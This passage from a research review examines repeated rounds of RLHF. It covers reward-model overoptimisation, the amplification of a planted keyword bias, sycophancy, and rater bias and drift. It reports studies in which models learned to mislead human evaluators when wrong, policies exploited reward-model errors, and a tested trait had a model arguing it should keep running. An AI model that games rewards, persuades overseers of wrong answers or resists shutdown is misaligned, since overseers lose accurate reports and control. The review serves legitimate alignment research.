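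| Round | Total pairs | Only the preferred answer has "AI" | Both have it | Neither has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,120 | 41.21% (about 2,110) | 3.12% | 55.55% |
| 2 | 7,680 | 28.52% (about 2,190) | 34.38% | 37.03% |
| 3 | 10,240 | 22.48% (about 2,300) | 49.69% | 27.77% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 18.32% (about 2,340) | 59.41% | 22.22% |
| 5 | 15,360 | 16.88% (about 2,590) | 64.52% | 18.56% |

After round 1, the policy used the word in nearly every answer, so only about 80 of the 2,560 pairs added for round 2 had one answer with the word and one without.

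The judge's new labels diluted the evidence in favour of the word but did not contradict it. The old mixed pairs stayed in the data, so the number of mixed pairs grew even as their share fell. The number of pairs with the word only in the rejected answer stayed below ten throughout, compared with more than 2,000 with it only in the preferred answer.

### Why dilution might slow the growth

Hahm and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the falling share of pairs in which only the preferred answer had the word. The idealised derivation would not predict a slowdown for this reason, because it does not depend on the number of mixed pairs, and the judge's choices within those pairs were as one-sided in round 5 as in round 1. But real reward models get limited training, and if most of it goes to pairs that differ in other ways, the reward model may learn less about the word.

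The falling share of pairs that favoured the word can't be the whole explanation, because it was still 16.88% in round 5, more than three times the 5% that had been enough for amplification in the earlier control. That control involved selecting among finished answers instead of training a policy, which may account for some of the difference. The remaining pairs in the control were also ordinary HH-RLHF comparisons, while most of those in round 5 compared two answers that both contained the word.

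Such pairs could have weakened the preference for the word in two ways. First, the reward model had to use some other property, such as accuracy, to predict the winner. That property would also explain many of the old mixed pairs, so the model would give the word itself fewer points. Second, the judge's bias against the word may have begun to affect the results, with GPT-4.1 choosing the answer that mentioned AI less often when two were about equally good. Researchers could test both ideas by giving each round's reward model the same set of pairs with similar content and checking whether its preference for "AI" fell from the original 76.9%.

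The first idea does not easily explain why quality improved more slowly, because a reward model that had become better at recognising accuracy should have helped the policy improve faster. The new pairs may have mostly compared good answers with other good answers. They would then have taught the reward model fine distinctions, while a policy that restarted from the initial model first needed to learn the coarse difference between its good and poor answers.

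The starting model also limited what any reward model could achieve, because it had few good answers without the word for training to build on. Discouraging the word would have discouraged most of the starting model's good answers too. Hahm and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tried three reward-model designs meant to resist misleading patterns in the data. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's, so 50% would mean no improvement.

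| Reward-model design, one round of PPO | Highest share of answers with "AI" | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM, which tries to discard information irrelevant to preferences | 59% | 64% |
| RRM, which adds comparisons with answers to other prompts | 67% | 70% |
| WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models | About 100% | Above 90% |

The researchers conclude on their project page that changing the reward model is unlikely to be enough, and that developers need to separate quality from the unwanted trait when they generate answers, label them or train on them. For this model, a developer might write good answers without "AI" and train the policy on them, so that it can avoid the word without losing quality.

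It is also unclear whether the suppression in round 5 would have lasted. The new pairs in round 5 came from round 4's best policy, and about 250 of them were mixed, up from about 40 in the previous batch. Almost all of the 250 favoured the word. So when a policy uses the word less, mixed pairs return and again reward the word. A sixth round might have revived the bias, or use of the word might have settled at an intermediate level. Even within round 5, longer training might have spread the word further, because at β = 1,000 a very small remaining lead would in theory be enough.

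### Traits that run out of mixed pairs and traits that do not

Raters will run out of pairs in which only one answer has a given yes-or-no trait, as they did with the keyword "AI". This won't happen with length, because a rater who always picks the longer answer can do so as easily when answers average 400 words as when they averaged 100.

The process that slowed the spread of "AI" would therefore not slow growth in length by itself. That would require something else, such as a rater with an ideal length in mind, a length penalty or a cap on output.

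This contrast is an inference from how pairs work, and no experiment described so far has tested it directly. It fits the runs without a length control, whose answers were longest in the final round. But those runs continued training from the latest policy, while Hahm's team restarted from the initial model each time, so the experiments differed in more than the kind of trait.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained models through repeated cycles of DPO and used GPT-4o-mini to score other traits, such as superstitious optimism, from 1 to 100. No rater chose between answers. After an initial cycle that introduced the trait, the latest model's answers always counted as preferred and the initial model's as rejected. Superstitious optimism rose or held steady in most settings when each cycle trained the latest model further, and in some runs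 it reached an extreme. The trait mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted from the initial model.

These results show that a graded trait can keep getting stronger after a model has acquired it. They do not isolate the effect of the trait being graded, because every pair compared the latest model with the initial one, and even a yes-or-no trait would have kept producing mixed pairs that way. Roe and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which Ren and colleagues argue that iterated training amplifies a model's existing biases and support this with a DPO experiment on length.

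A trait can appear all-or-nothing or a matter of degree, depending on how researchers measure it. Hahm's team counted an answer as biased if it contained "AI", so the rate could not exceed 100%. But an answer can mention AI once or in every sentence, and a sample answer from late in their PPO training used the word excessively. If a reward model gives points for each mention, two answers that both contain the word can receive different rewards, and the bias can keep growing after the measured rate has levelled off. Agreement with a user's false belief can grow in the same way, from a brief concession to enthusiastic praise. A developer who checks only whether the trait is present would miss this growth.

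### How far the result extends

Hahm and colleagues engineered the link between quality and the word, and they leave open whether such links arise naturally in standard training. They cite two earlier findings as reasons to think they do. Reward models trained to prefer truthful statements showed a political leaning, and models trained with reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek-R1, were more likely to pursue instrumental goals (intermediate aims such as acquiring resources). Neither finding shows a link as strong as the one in this experiment. The control with the weak link is probably a better guide to ordinary models, and in that control the word still became three times as common among the selected answers.

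The researchers also tested nine other traits, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and arguments by the model that it should keep running. All nine became more common as the researchers picked the best answer from larger sets. They had again deliberately linked each trait to quality, and they ran these tests for only one round. The five-round result comes from one word and one starting model.

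The same AI judge, GPT-4.1, labelled every training pair and measured the final quality. In the survey, the answer that people chose as best ranked above the one they chose as worst in 75.35% of the judge's rankings, which is some reassurance about the first round. The survey did not cover the later rounds, in which nearly every answer mentioned AI. People who kept seeing the word in answers about cooking or travel might have started to mark answers down for it, or stopped noticing it. GPT-4.1 judged each batch with no memory of the previous ones, so its standard could not change in either way.

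## Repeated rounds with a simulated rater who never changes

Hahm and colleagues could see which answers their AI judge preferred, but not a score for each one. To measure a reward model's mistakes, researchers need a rater that can score any answer. They usually use a second reward model, much larger than the one they are training, and treat its scores as the truth.

### A large reward model in place of people

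Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a simulated rater because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. Their "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and then optimised policies against them. Because the gold model could score everything the policies wrote, the researchers could see when the learned score and the gold score diverged.

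Both scores rose at first. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the learned score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better among the labelled pairs, a reward model may reward length without limit, and the policy will keep writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

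For policies trained with reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The larger b is, the sooner the curve turns down. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more labels also raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance.

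Gao and colleagues used the curve to estimate the value of repeated rounds. Suppose developers split the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model at the start of each. Every round covers a distance of d/k and gains (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)), so the total is

R = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

The rounds therefore add b · d · log k to the score. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Taken literally, it is very optimistic, because each round could reach the peak of its own curve, and four rounds would gain four times as much as the best single round. The researchers expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds and left testing this to others.

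### Four rounds of new labels

Wolf and colleagues carried out such an experiment with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. The gold model, a public reward model with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human raters. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model supplied the preferences. The researchers trained a new reward model and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it, with a KL penalty weight of 0.0001, or β = 10,000 in the notation used here. A penalty this weak allows a lot of overoptimisation. They ran four rounds and repeated most settings with eight random seeds and one with four.

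Results were best when the researchers kept all the labels from earlier rounds and restarted the policy from the original model each time. This narrowed the gap between the learned score and the gold score from round to round, and the policy reached a higher gold score for a given KL divergence, though the gains were small after the third round. In round 1, the gold score collapsed once the divergence passed about 200, and it ended below zero. By round 4, policies that restarted each time kept a positive gold score even at that divergence, whichever labels the researchers had kept.

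Average scores can hide disagreements about the very best and worst answers, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two models' scores. The distributions grew more alike early in each round, then diverged as the policy moved far from its starting point. They diverged fastest in round 1. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every setting.

### Keeping or discarding old labels

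When the researchers kept all labels, each new round added labels for the latest policy's answers, and the total number of labels grew from 1,000 to 4,000. The growth alone might have helped a great deal, since 1,000 comparisons is below the threshold Gao and colleagues found, although that threshold may not apply to other models.

Runs that trained each reward model on only the newest 1,000 labels give some idea of what new answers contribute, because the dataset didn't grow. These runs also did much better in round 4 than in round 1, though this setting had only four seeds. Training on a fixed-size sample from all batches worked slightly better than training on the newest batch, and keeping all labels worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Combining the old reward models instead of the old labels might reduce training. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging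 the reward models' scores or weights did no better than using the latest one alone. With the larger models, averaging the scores did nearly as well as keeping all labels.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much extra labels help by themselves. The study used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and a single round of training. The policy's gain over its starting model grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, provided the policy was allowed to move far enough. If we apply this rule to Wolf's figures, the second thousand labels would raise the gain by 4.9%, the third by 2.6% and the fourth by 1.8%. These shrinking increases fit the small improvements after round 3. But the rule describes a policy that stops at a suitable distance, so we can't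 use it to estimate how much the extra labels did to prevent the collapse seen in round 1. For that, we would need a run with 4,000 labels that all concern the original model's answers.

Old labels also mattered in a much simpler setting. Gauthier and colleagues replaced the language model with a policy that chooses a point in a ten-dimensional space, where the true score peaks at one known spot. The reward model was a small neural network trained on the 50 most recent samples. Over 4,000 rounds, the policy first approached the peak and then drifted away. Keeping the last 500 samples did not reliably help, but keeping the full history brought the policy close to the peak, as did using a larger reward model with only 50 samples. In this setting, the policy drifted when the reward model was both too small to represent the true scores and no longer trained on earlier samples. *CharacterFlywheel*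 (2026) reports that reward models for a production chatbot remained accurate on old batches of preferences as developers added new ones, so forgetting is not inevitable in commercial systems either.

### Restarting or continuing

Wolf and colleagues also tested policies that continued from the previous round's weights, and these did worst. They overoptimised in rounds 1 and 2, and their mean gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds 3 and 4. The reward models for these policies were trained on a fixed-size sample of all the labels. Runs that sampled labels the same way but restarted from the original model improved in every round, so the difference came from the starting point.

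The researchers blame a loss of variety, because long training narrows the range of answers a policy gives. This could block recovery in two ways. The gold model would receive pairs of nearly identical answers, which show little about what makes an answer better. Even a well-corrected reward model could not easily promote good answers that the policy had almost stopped giving.

Gauthier and colleagues describe another obstacle. When a policy finds a kind of answer that the reward model overrates, the next batch of labels lowers that answer's score, but by then the policy may have moved on to another kind that the reward model also overrates. Their own policy also continued from round to round, yet it came close to the peak when the reward model was trained on the labels from every round so far. Wolf's continuing policies might therefore have done better with all the labels.

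A compromise is to start each round from a blend of old and new weights. The average gold score then improved steadily, but the worst overoptimised runs did not recover. Blending worked better with the larger reward model. Wolf and colleagues suspect that with more rounds it could match restarting, and they stress that stopping early is important for developers who do not restart. Restarting also has a drawback, because it discards what the policy learned and limits how much later rounds can improve it.

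The poor results of continuing from the previous round's policy do not quite refute the forecast by Gao and colleagues. Their formula assumes that each round builds on the last, but it works best if every round stops near its peak. Wolf's continuing policies went well past the peak in round 1 and began round 2 from a loss. The formula does not apply to the successful runs, because they restarted each round and their distances did not accumulate across rounds.

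Rounds can also go wrong when the training method has no reward model that could contain errors. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse a relative of DPO that trains directly on preferences. Each round produces the policy

π_new(i) ∝ π_ref(i) · exp(β · w_i)

where π_ref is the reference policy, ∝ means "proportional to", and w_i is the probability that the rater prefers answer i to an answer drawn at random from those on offer. The rater's preferences never change. If both the reference and the answers on offer come from the latest policy, the outcome depends on what those preferences look like. A rater with a consistent ranking can drive the policy towards giving the top answer every time, much as a moving KL penalty let a constant preference accumulate in the earlier calculation.

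A rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can instead make the policy oscillate. Once most answers are A, C has the highest w because it beats A, so the policy moves to C, then to B, and then back to A. Chen and colleagues prove that such failures can occur when updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current policy. They also identify settings in which the policy always settles.

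Wolf and colleagues discuss a similar question for reward models. Ideally, the rounds would end with a reward model that stays the same when developers train a policy against it, collect new labels and retrain it. They point out that known proofs of convergence require that small changes in the reward model's scores cause only small changes in the policy, and PPO does not guarantee this.

### Whose errors the rounds correct

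In all the gold-model experiments, the gold model is the rater. To see what this leaves out, take an answer that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it. Let r be the agreeing answer's lead in the reward model's scores, s its lead in the rater's own judgement, and q the lead it deserves under the intended criterion. Then

r − q = (r − s) + (s − q)

The first bracket is the reward model's error about the rater, and the second is the rater's error about quality. Wolf and colleagues found that the first shrank. Their experiment can't measure the second because they treat the gold score as the truth, which makes s equal to q.

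Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If raters can't see the difference, a more accurate model of their judgements will reward the illusion more reliably.

A more accurate reward model can make a biased policy more sycophantic. In the earlier example of a 60% preference for agreement, s was 0.41 and the starting model agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time. Suppose a reward model trained on too few labels learns a lead of only 0.1. Training at β = 5 then raises agreement to 29%. If later rounds correct the lead to 0.41, and each restarts from the original model, agreement rises to 65.5%. If the first reward model had instead learned a lead of 0.9, agreement would have been 96% after round 1 and then fallen to the same 65.5%. The reward model moves closer to the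 rater in both cases, so both would count as successes in a gold-model experiment. But the policy becomes less sycophantic only in the second case, and it still agrees with false beliefs far more often than it did before training.

Wolf's result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that retraining must reinforce the reward model's mistakes. The mistakes shrank when all labels were kept and the policy was restarted each round. They can still persist or grow under other conditions, as they did when the policy was carried over between rounds and in Gauthier's experiments. In the keyword experiment, which used the same method as Wolf's best setting, the later rounds also suppressed the unwanted word.

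The result does not apply to the version that starts with biased raters, because raters who favour confident or agreeable answers in every round repeat the error in their new labels. It also does not show whether raters' standards change, because a gold model scores each answer separately and gives the same answer the same score in round 4 as in round 1, however long or flattering the other answers have become.

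Gold models may well be biased too. Singhal and colleagues found that the scores of a reward model trained on human labels closely followed length, and a larger model could have a similar bias. If Wolf's gold model did, the best setting would have reproduced that bias more faithfully than the others. Wolf's team did not track length or any other cue. Aouad and colleagues tested imperfect labels, but the errors were random, so the response the gold model rated lower sometimes won by chance. The gain still grew in the same way with the number of labels.

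Gauthier and colleagues come closest to measuring quality independently of the rater. In a test with language models, their rater was a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B that scored answers by how predictable their wording was to that model. They compared ordinary training with a method that penalizes answers the reward model seems to overrate. After 500 rounds of one prompt each, a different model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged how truthfully the trained policies answered 817 questions. One version of the method used the rater's actual preferences to identify overrated answers, and it beat ordinary training in 63% of the comparisons that were not ties. The other version inferred which answers were overrated from how the reward model's scores changed after retraining, and it won 55%.

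Correcting the reward model's errors in predicting a crude rater's preferences thus also produced answers that another judge found more truthful. This is plausible if some of the answers the reward model overrated were bad by anyone's standard. But the experiment compares two training methods only after the last round, so it doesn't show whether the policy acquired the rater's preference for predictable wording or whether that preference grew over the rounds.

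Researchers could test this with two copies of one gold model. The first would label the answers after adding a small bonus for length to its scores, and the second would measure quality without the bonus. If repeated rounds only correct the reward model's errors, the reward model should agree more closely with the first copy while the answers settle at the length the bonus supports. The labels would need some randomness. Gao and colleagues always preferred the answer with the higher score, and under that rule even a tiny bonus would decide every comparison between otherwise equal answers.

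## Repeated rounds with human raters, and whether their standard moves

Human raters, unlike simulated ones, may change their standard after reading thousands of a model's answers. Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023 published unusually detailed accounts of repeated rounds with human raters. The models they describe are now several generations old, but the accounts show how such rounds work and what the developers did and did not measure.

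### Anthropic's weekly rounds

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail the project that produced the HH-RLHF dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. The researchers mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. When the researchers reviewed their workforce, roughly twenty people had produced about 80% of the data, so a habit shared by a few of them could have affected a large share of the labels.

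The helpfulness comparisons came in three batches. The first 44,000 compared answers from the starting model. Another 52,000 compared answers that an early reward model had selected, usually as the best of 16. The last 22,000 compared answers from policies trained with RLHF, which the researchers replaced roughly once a week for about five weeks. In each cycle, they added the new labels to the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch. Wolf's later simulations of repeated rounds also supported the combination of keeping every label and restarting the policy.

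The researchers wanted the new labels to keep the reward model reliable as answers improved. The final reward model correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices in 74% of held-out comparisons from the first batch, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Bai and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that good answers are harder to tell apart than poor ones. A change in the raters' standard could also have lowered accuracy, but the decline could have occurred without one.

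The final reward model remained overconfident, predicting that crowdworkers would prefer the trained policy to the starting model by a wider margin than they did. Some of the excess came from the test, because the reward model scored single replies at the end of conversations with other models, whereas the crowdworkers talked with the trained policy throughout. Some may have come from adding up differences in score. If answer A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that people will prefer A to C 98% of the time, but their choices may not be that consistent. The researchers also list errors in the reward model as a cause.

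One of their experiments is close to the control run needed to test for compounding. They trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers, and another on an equal mixture of the three batches, about 15,000 comparisons from each. Both runs used human raters, the same total number of labels and the same training settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so adding comparisons of newer answers helped more than adding the same number of comparisons of old ones.

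The comparison measured only which policy crowdworkers liked better. If the researchers had also counted how often each policy agreed with mistaken users, the difference would have been direct evidence on whether feedback through new pairs strengthens this tendency. Answer length would have been less informative because training cut every answer off at 128 tokens. The workforce also changed over the project. Bai and colleagues expect that its quality improved, and they note that this complicates judging the success of the rounds. The mixture may have won partly because better raters labelled some of it.

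At an earlier stage of the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive request, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. This habit came from the way the harmlessness data was collected, not from a preference for therapy among the raters. The researchers had asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and pick the *more* harmful of two replies. The labels therefore showed what to avoid but contained little about how to answer a difficult request thoughtfully, and a stock reply was an easy way to score well. The researchers partly solved the problem by including more helpfulness prompts in training. They did not track the habit from round to round, and the five weeks of new labels contained no harmlessness comparisons that could have corrected it.

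### Fourteen batches for Llama 2

Meta's programme was much larger. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report 1,418,091 human comparisons in 14 weekly batches and five successive RLHF versions of the chat model. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two answers from different variants of the model, following separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. They also rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure.

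The early versions learned mainly by imitation. The largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the next version trained on those. Up to the third version, the selected answers came only from the version just before. Each version started again from the base model, but it could still acquire its predecessor's habits by copying its answers. The third version also had more trouble writing rhyming poems than earlier ones. The researchers then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, which they say fixed the problem.

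The answers that annotators compared grew longer over the programme.

| Weekly batch | Comparisons | Average turns per dialogue | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 159 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 3.9 | 196 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 163 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 3.6 | 212 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 3.8 | 251 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 259 |

Answers in the last batch were 63% longer than in the first. This resembles the growth in the AI-labelled runs without length control, but it could have other causes. At Meta's request, annotators moved from simple prompts to harder ones, which may need longer answers. Meta also recruited more annotators over time. The figures pool safety and helpfulness prompts, so a change in the mixture would also affect the average. Touvron and colleagues say they deliberately collected more multi-turn dialogues, but the number of turns was no higher at the end than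 at the start, so longer dialogues are unlikely to explain much of the growth. To connect the growth to the raters, we would need the lengths of winning and losing answers separately for each batch.

Growth also slowed, with an increase of only 3% over the last three batches. This could mean that annotators had begun to find the answers long enough, or that the prompts had stopped getting harder.

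Over successive batches, annotators marked a much larger share of pairs as negligibly better or unsure, and a smaller share as significantly better. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the model's improvement, which left annotators choosing between two good answers.

A constant bias can decide more labels under these conditions. In an invented example, the log-odds of an answer winning equal its lead in quality, plus 0.5 if it is the more confident of the two. A less confident answer that leads by 2 points in quality wins 82% of the time, but one that leads by 0.3 wins 45% of the time. The raters' preference for confidence is the same in both cases, but it reverses the majority only when the answers are close in quality. An ideal reward model would separate the two influences and give confidence the same 0.5 points in every round, but a real one trained on limited data with many close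 pairs may not separate them as well.

Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of choices when annotators rated one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they rated the difference negligible or were unsure. If annotators had usually decided these close calls by a simple cue, such as picking the longer answer, the model could have learned that rule and scored much higher. This rough check suggests that most of the close calls were noise. A bias of a few percentage points may still have been present, which would be enough to matter under strong optimisation.

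Meta required raters to choose and kept the pairs they were unsure about, while Anthropic discarded every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. If raters know when they are unsure, Anthropic's rule removes many of the labels that a superficial cue is most likely to decide.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a smaller case outside chat models. People asked an agent to build towers in various ways, and the researchers ran two rounds of feedback and retraining as a proof of concept, starting from 55,000 episodes. Raters can see whether a tower stands where the user wanted it more easily than they can tell whether a reply is accurate, so superficial cues have less room to influence their judgments here than in conversation.

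Later disclosures from developers cover only parts of the process. *CharacterFlywheel*, for example, reports that a reward model's accuracy on old batches stayed stable. This shows that the model still predicts the labels people gave earlier, but not whether the same people would give those labels now.

### Judges who share the raters' bias

Both companies measured progress largely by win rates. Suppose evaluators' log-odds of preferring the new model to the old one are

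log(P / (1 − P)) = Δq + Δb

where P is the new model's win rate, Δq is its gain in quality and Δb is what it gains from the evaluators' bias. The win rate depends only on the sum. A new model that is no better but sounds more confident can win 60% of comparisons if evaluators' taste for confidence is worth 0.41 points. Adding more evaluators makes the estimate of the sum more precise without separating its parts. If the evaluators share the training raters' bias, the training will have pushed the model towards exactly the answers they overrate.

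Anthropic's crowdworkers had at least one such bias, as they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Bai and colleagues had told them that "lying isn't helpful" and to reward only answers that were honest as well as helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. A policy that learned to invent links would have won more comparisons while becoming less honest. The researchers also agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of some 320 comparisons. This low figure could reflect noise as well as bias, but it suggests that the choice of evaluator could change the result.

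Crowdworkers also preferred the final Anthropic model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers advise interpreting this result with caution. In the formula, 57% corresponds to a sum of 0.28. A fairly small shared preference for the model's style could account for all of it.

Meta used several judges to compare its chat model with ChatGPT. According to Meta's own reward models, its model had overtaken ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third RLHF version. Touvron and colleagues worried that the reward models might favour Meta's model, so they also used GPT-4 as a judge. This gave the latest version a smaller advantage, but its win rate was still above 60%. Human raters separately compared helpfulness on about 4,000 prompts. The largest model won 36% of these comparisons and tied 31.5%, so it won about 53% of those that were not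 ties.

The advantage was largest with the judge most closely related to the training. A bias shared by the policy and its reward model would produce this pattern, but the human judges also rated different prompts from the other two judges, which could also have contributed. The human judges weren't a neutral standard either, since they might have shared the annotators' tastes.

As another safeguard against drift, Meta compared its reward models with a more general one trained on public preference data. It saw no divergence and suggested that the repeated updates may have helped. This check can detect a policy that exploits a peculiarity of one reward model. It would probably not detect a preference for confident or agreeable answers, because the public data also came from human choices and may contain the same preference. To detect a shared bias, developers need a measure of an answer's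 quality that does not depend on what raters like, such as whether its facts are correct or its code works.

### More convincing errors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares what human evaluators approve of with what is correct, using questions with known answers and programming problems with automatic tests. It concludes that training on an imperfect reward taught models to exploit human weaknesses and to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong.

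A control experiment supports the claim that the reward was the cause. The researchers rewarded a model only when its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, this reward did not encourage good explanations, and evaluators often said they were unsure because the model's explanations were unconvincing. A developer who looked only at approval might have rejected the model even though it had become more accurate.

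These results are relevant to the fifth step of the proposed loop, in which raters judge new answers against a shifted baseline. They suggest that raters can judge less accurately in a later round without changing their standard. An evaluator may still want correct answers but fail to recognize a wrong one because training has removed the signs that used to reveal it. The earlier division of a reward model's error into two parts treated the rater's own error about quality as fixed. Here that error depends on the policy, which has learned to write the answers that raters misjudge.

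Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 80% of the time before training. In the next round, once the wrong answers are well argued, they do so only 55% of the time. The log-odds of choosing the correct answer fall from 1.39 to 0.20. A reward model that fits the new labels perfectly will still reward correctness, but only about a seventh as strongly. If the raters' success rate falls below 50%, the new labels will favor the wrong answers.

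Errors can also become harder to catch just because they are rarer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) summarize research, mostly on visual search, in which people miss a larger proportion of targets when targets are rare and become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. A rater who checks answers for false statements is doing a similar task, so she may let a larger share of them pass as a model improves over several rounds and makes fewer. These studies did not test whether this happens in preference labelling, and reading an argument for mistakes differs a good deal from searching an image.

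### Categories that widen and criteria that change

Sometimes the standard moves, and it can move in the opposite direction from that found in visual search. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (*Science*, 2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had people sort items into categories while changing how common each category was. When people judged dots ranging from purple to blue, they began to call purple dots blue as blue dots became rare. When threatening faces became rare, they judged neutral faces threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they judged innocuous requests unethical. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people about it, or instructed and paid them to resist it.

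Preference raters could respond in the same way to answers that training has made rare. For example, if one round of training makes blunt corrections rare, a rater who dislikes them might start to count a plain "that isn't quite right" as blunt. If she marks it down, the next round will discourage plain corrections too, and the model could drift towards agreeing with users even though her dislike of bluntness hasn't grown. The same process could also help if raters become stricter about vague claims as invented facts become rare.

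The analogy has a weakness, because Levari and colleagues had people classify single items, whereas a preference rater compares two answers. If she always prefers the less blunt answer, her choice is the same wherever she draws the line between blunt and polite. The line affects her choice only if she ignores bluntness until an answer crosses it.

A simple example using answer length illustrates the difference. Suppose raters consider answers below some cutoff too short. If only one answer in a pair is too short, they choose the other one. Otherwise they ignore length. Suppose also that the cutoff starts at 200 words and that answers initially average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 100 (so about two-thirds are between 100 and 300 words). Each round raises the average by 200 words multiplied by the share of pairs that length decides. In round 1, half the pairs have one answer on each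 side of the cutoff, so the average rises by 100 words to 300.

If the line stays at 200 words, 27% of pairs are split in round 2 and 12% in round 3, and the average rises to 353 and then 377 words. If the line moves up with the average, half the pairs are split in each round, and the average rises to 400 and then 500. The growth rate here is arbitrary, but the outcome depends on whether "too short" means shorter than 200 words or shorter than what raters usually see.

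Raters who tire of long answers would stop or reverse the growth in length. After reading many introductory paragraphs, they might notice that these add nothing and begin to choose answers without them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, 2024), a study of people who build tests for language models, makes this kind of change plausible. It presents EvalGen, a tool that helps users write criteria and asks them to grade a sample of a model's outputs. Users needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria, and some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs they had seen. Shankar calls this "criteria drift".

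These users were not comparing pairs of answers for training or going through rounds of RLHF. Still, Shankar's findings give a reason not to treat every change in a rater's standard as an error. A rater who has never seen a padded answer is unlikely to list padding among her dislikes. If she adds it after reading a hundred of them, her new labels are probably closer to what the developer intended than her old ones were. Keeping the old labels worked best with a rater whose standard never changed, but in this case it would dilute the better labels.

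A widening category and a newly discovered criterion could therefore have opposite effects on the same cue. Raters who usually read 400-word answers might find 300 words short, or they might find 400 words tedious. The psychological studies do not show which is more likely in preference labelling. It may depend on whether the cue still seems useful. More detail can look like an improvement for a long time, but an unnecessary compliment is likely to annoy raters once they have read it in every answer.

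Bai and colleagues give a small hint from an actual training programme that raters' standards may shift. Their crowdworkers distinguished less sharply between some of the weaker models than crowdworkers had in an earlier project. The researchers mainly suspect a change in how the models generated answers, but they add that the workers' expectations may also have changed, because most of their recent conversations had been with better models. They did not test this, and a change in the workforce could have had the same effect.

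### Raters under strain

Standards could also move for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis is that stressful working conditions change what people reward. A rater who has spent weeks labelling disturbing material might, for example, come to prefer immediate emotional validation to a calmer reply. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call a sustained change of this kind a rater state shift. Writing s for the rater's state, they make her score for an answer depend on it:

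P_s(A ≻ B | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A | s) − r(x, B | s)))

The reward model's labels reflect P_s averaged over all the states in which raters worked, so a state that is common for a long period can bias the labels even when raters don't influence one another.

By the same equation, a change in raters' working conditions could look like a response to the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that rested raters choose a validating reply 50% of the time and strained raters choose it 70% of the time. If the strained share of the workforce rises from 10% in one round to 40% in the next, the validating reply's share of the labels rises from 52% to 58%, and its lead in the fitted scores rises from 0.08 to 0.32. A developer might conclude that raters had become used to warmer answers when only their workload had changed.

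To test the hypothesis, the paper sets out five predictions, minimum effect sizes for a first audit, and a pilot study on public models. It notes which predictions require companies' private data. It also proposes measuring a pattern of wording and structure that strained raters might have encouraged in models, but says nobody has yet shown this measure to be reliable or valid. Most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less comes from people who compare ordinary answers. The researchers suggest that strain might carry over into comparison work when the same people do both jobs, or arise directly from distressing conversations in the comparison tasks.

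Either possibility is hard to check with the available datasets. They often include the time of each label, but identifiers for individual raters are less reliable, and records of workload, breaks and earlier tasks are usually missing. An outside researcher could see that labels changed in March but not whether the same raters had changed their minds or new raters had replaced them.

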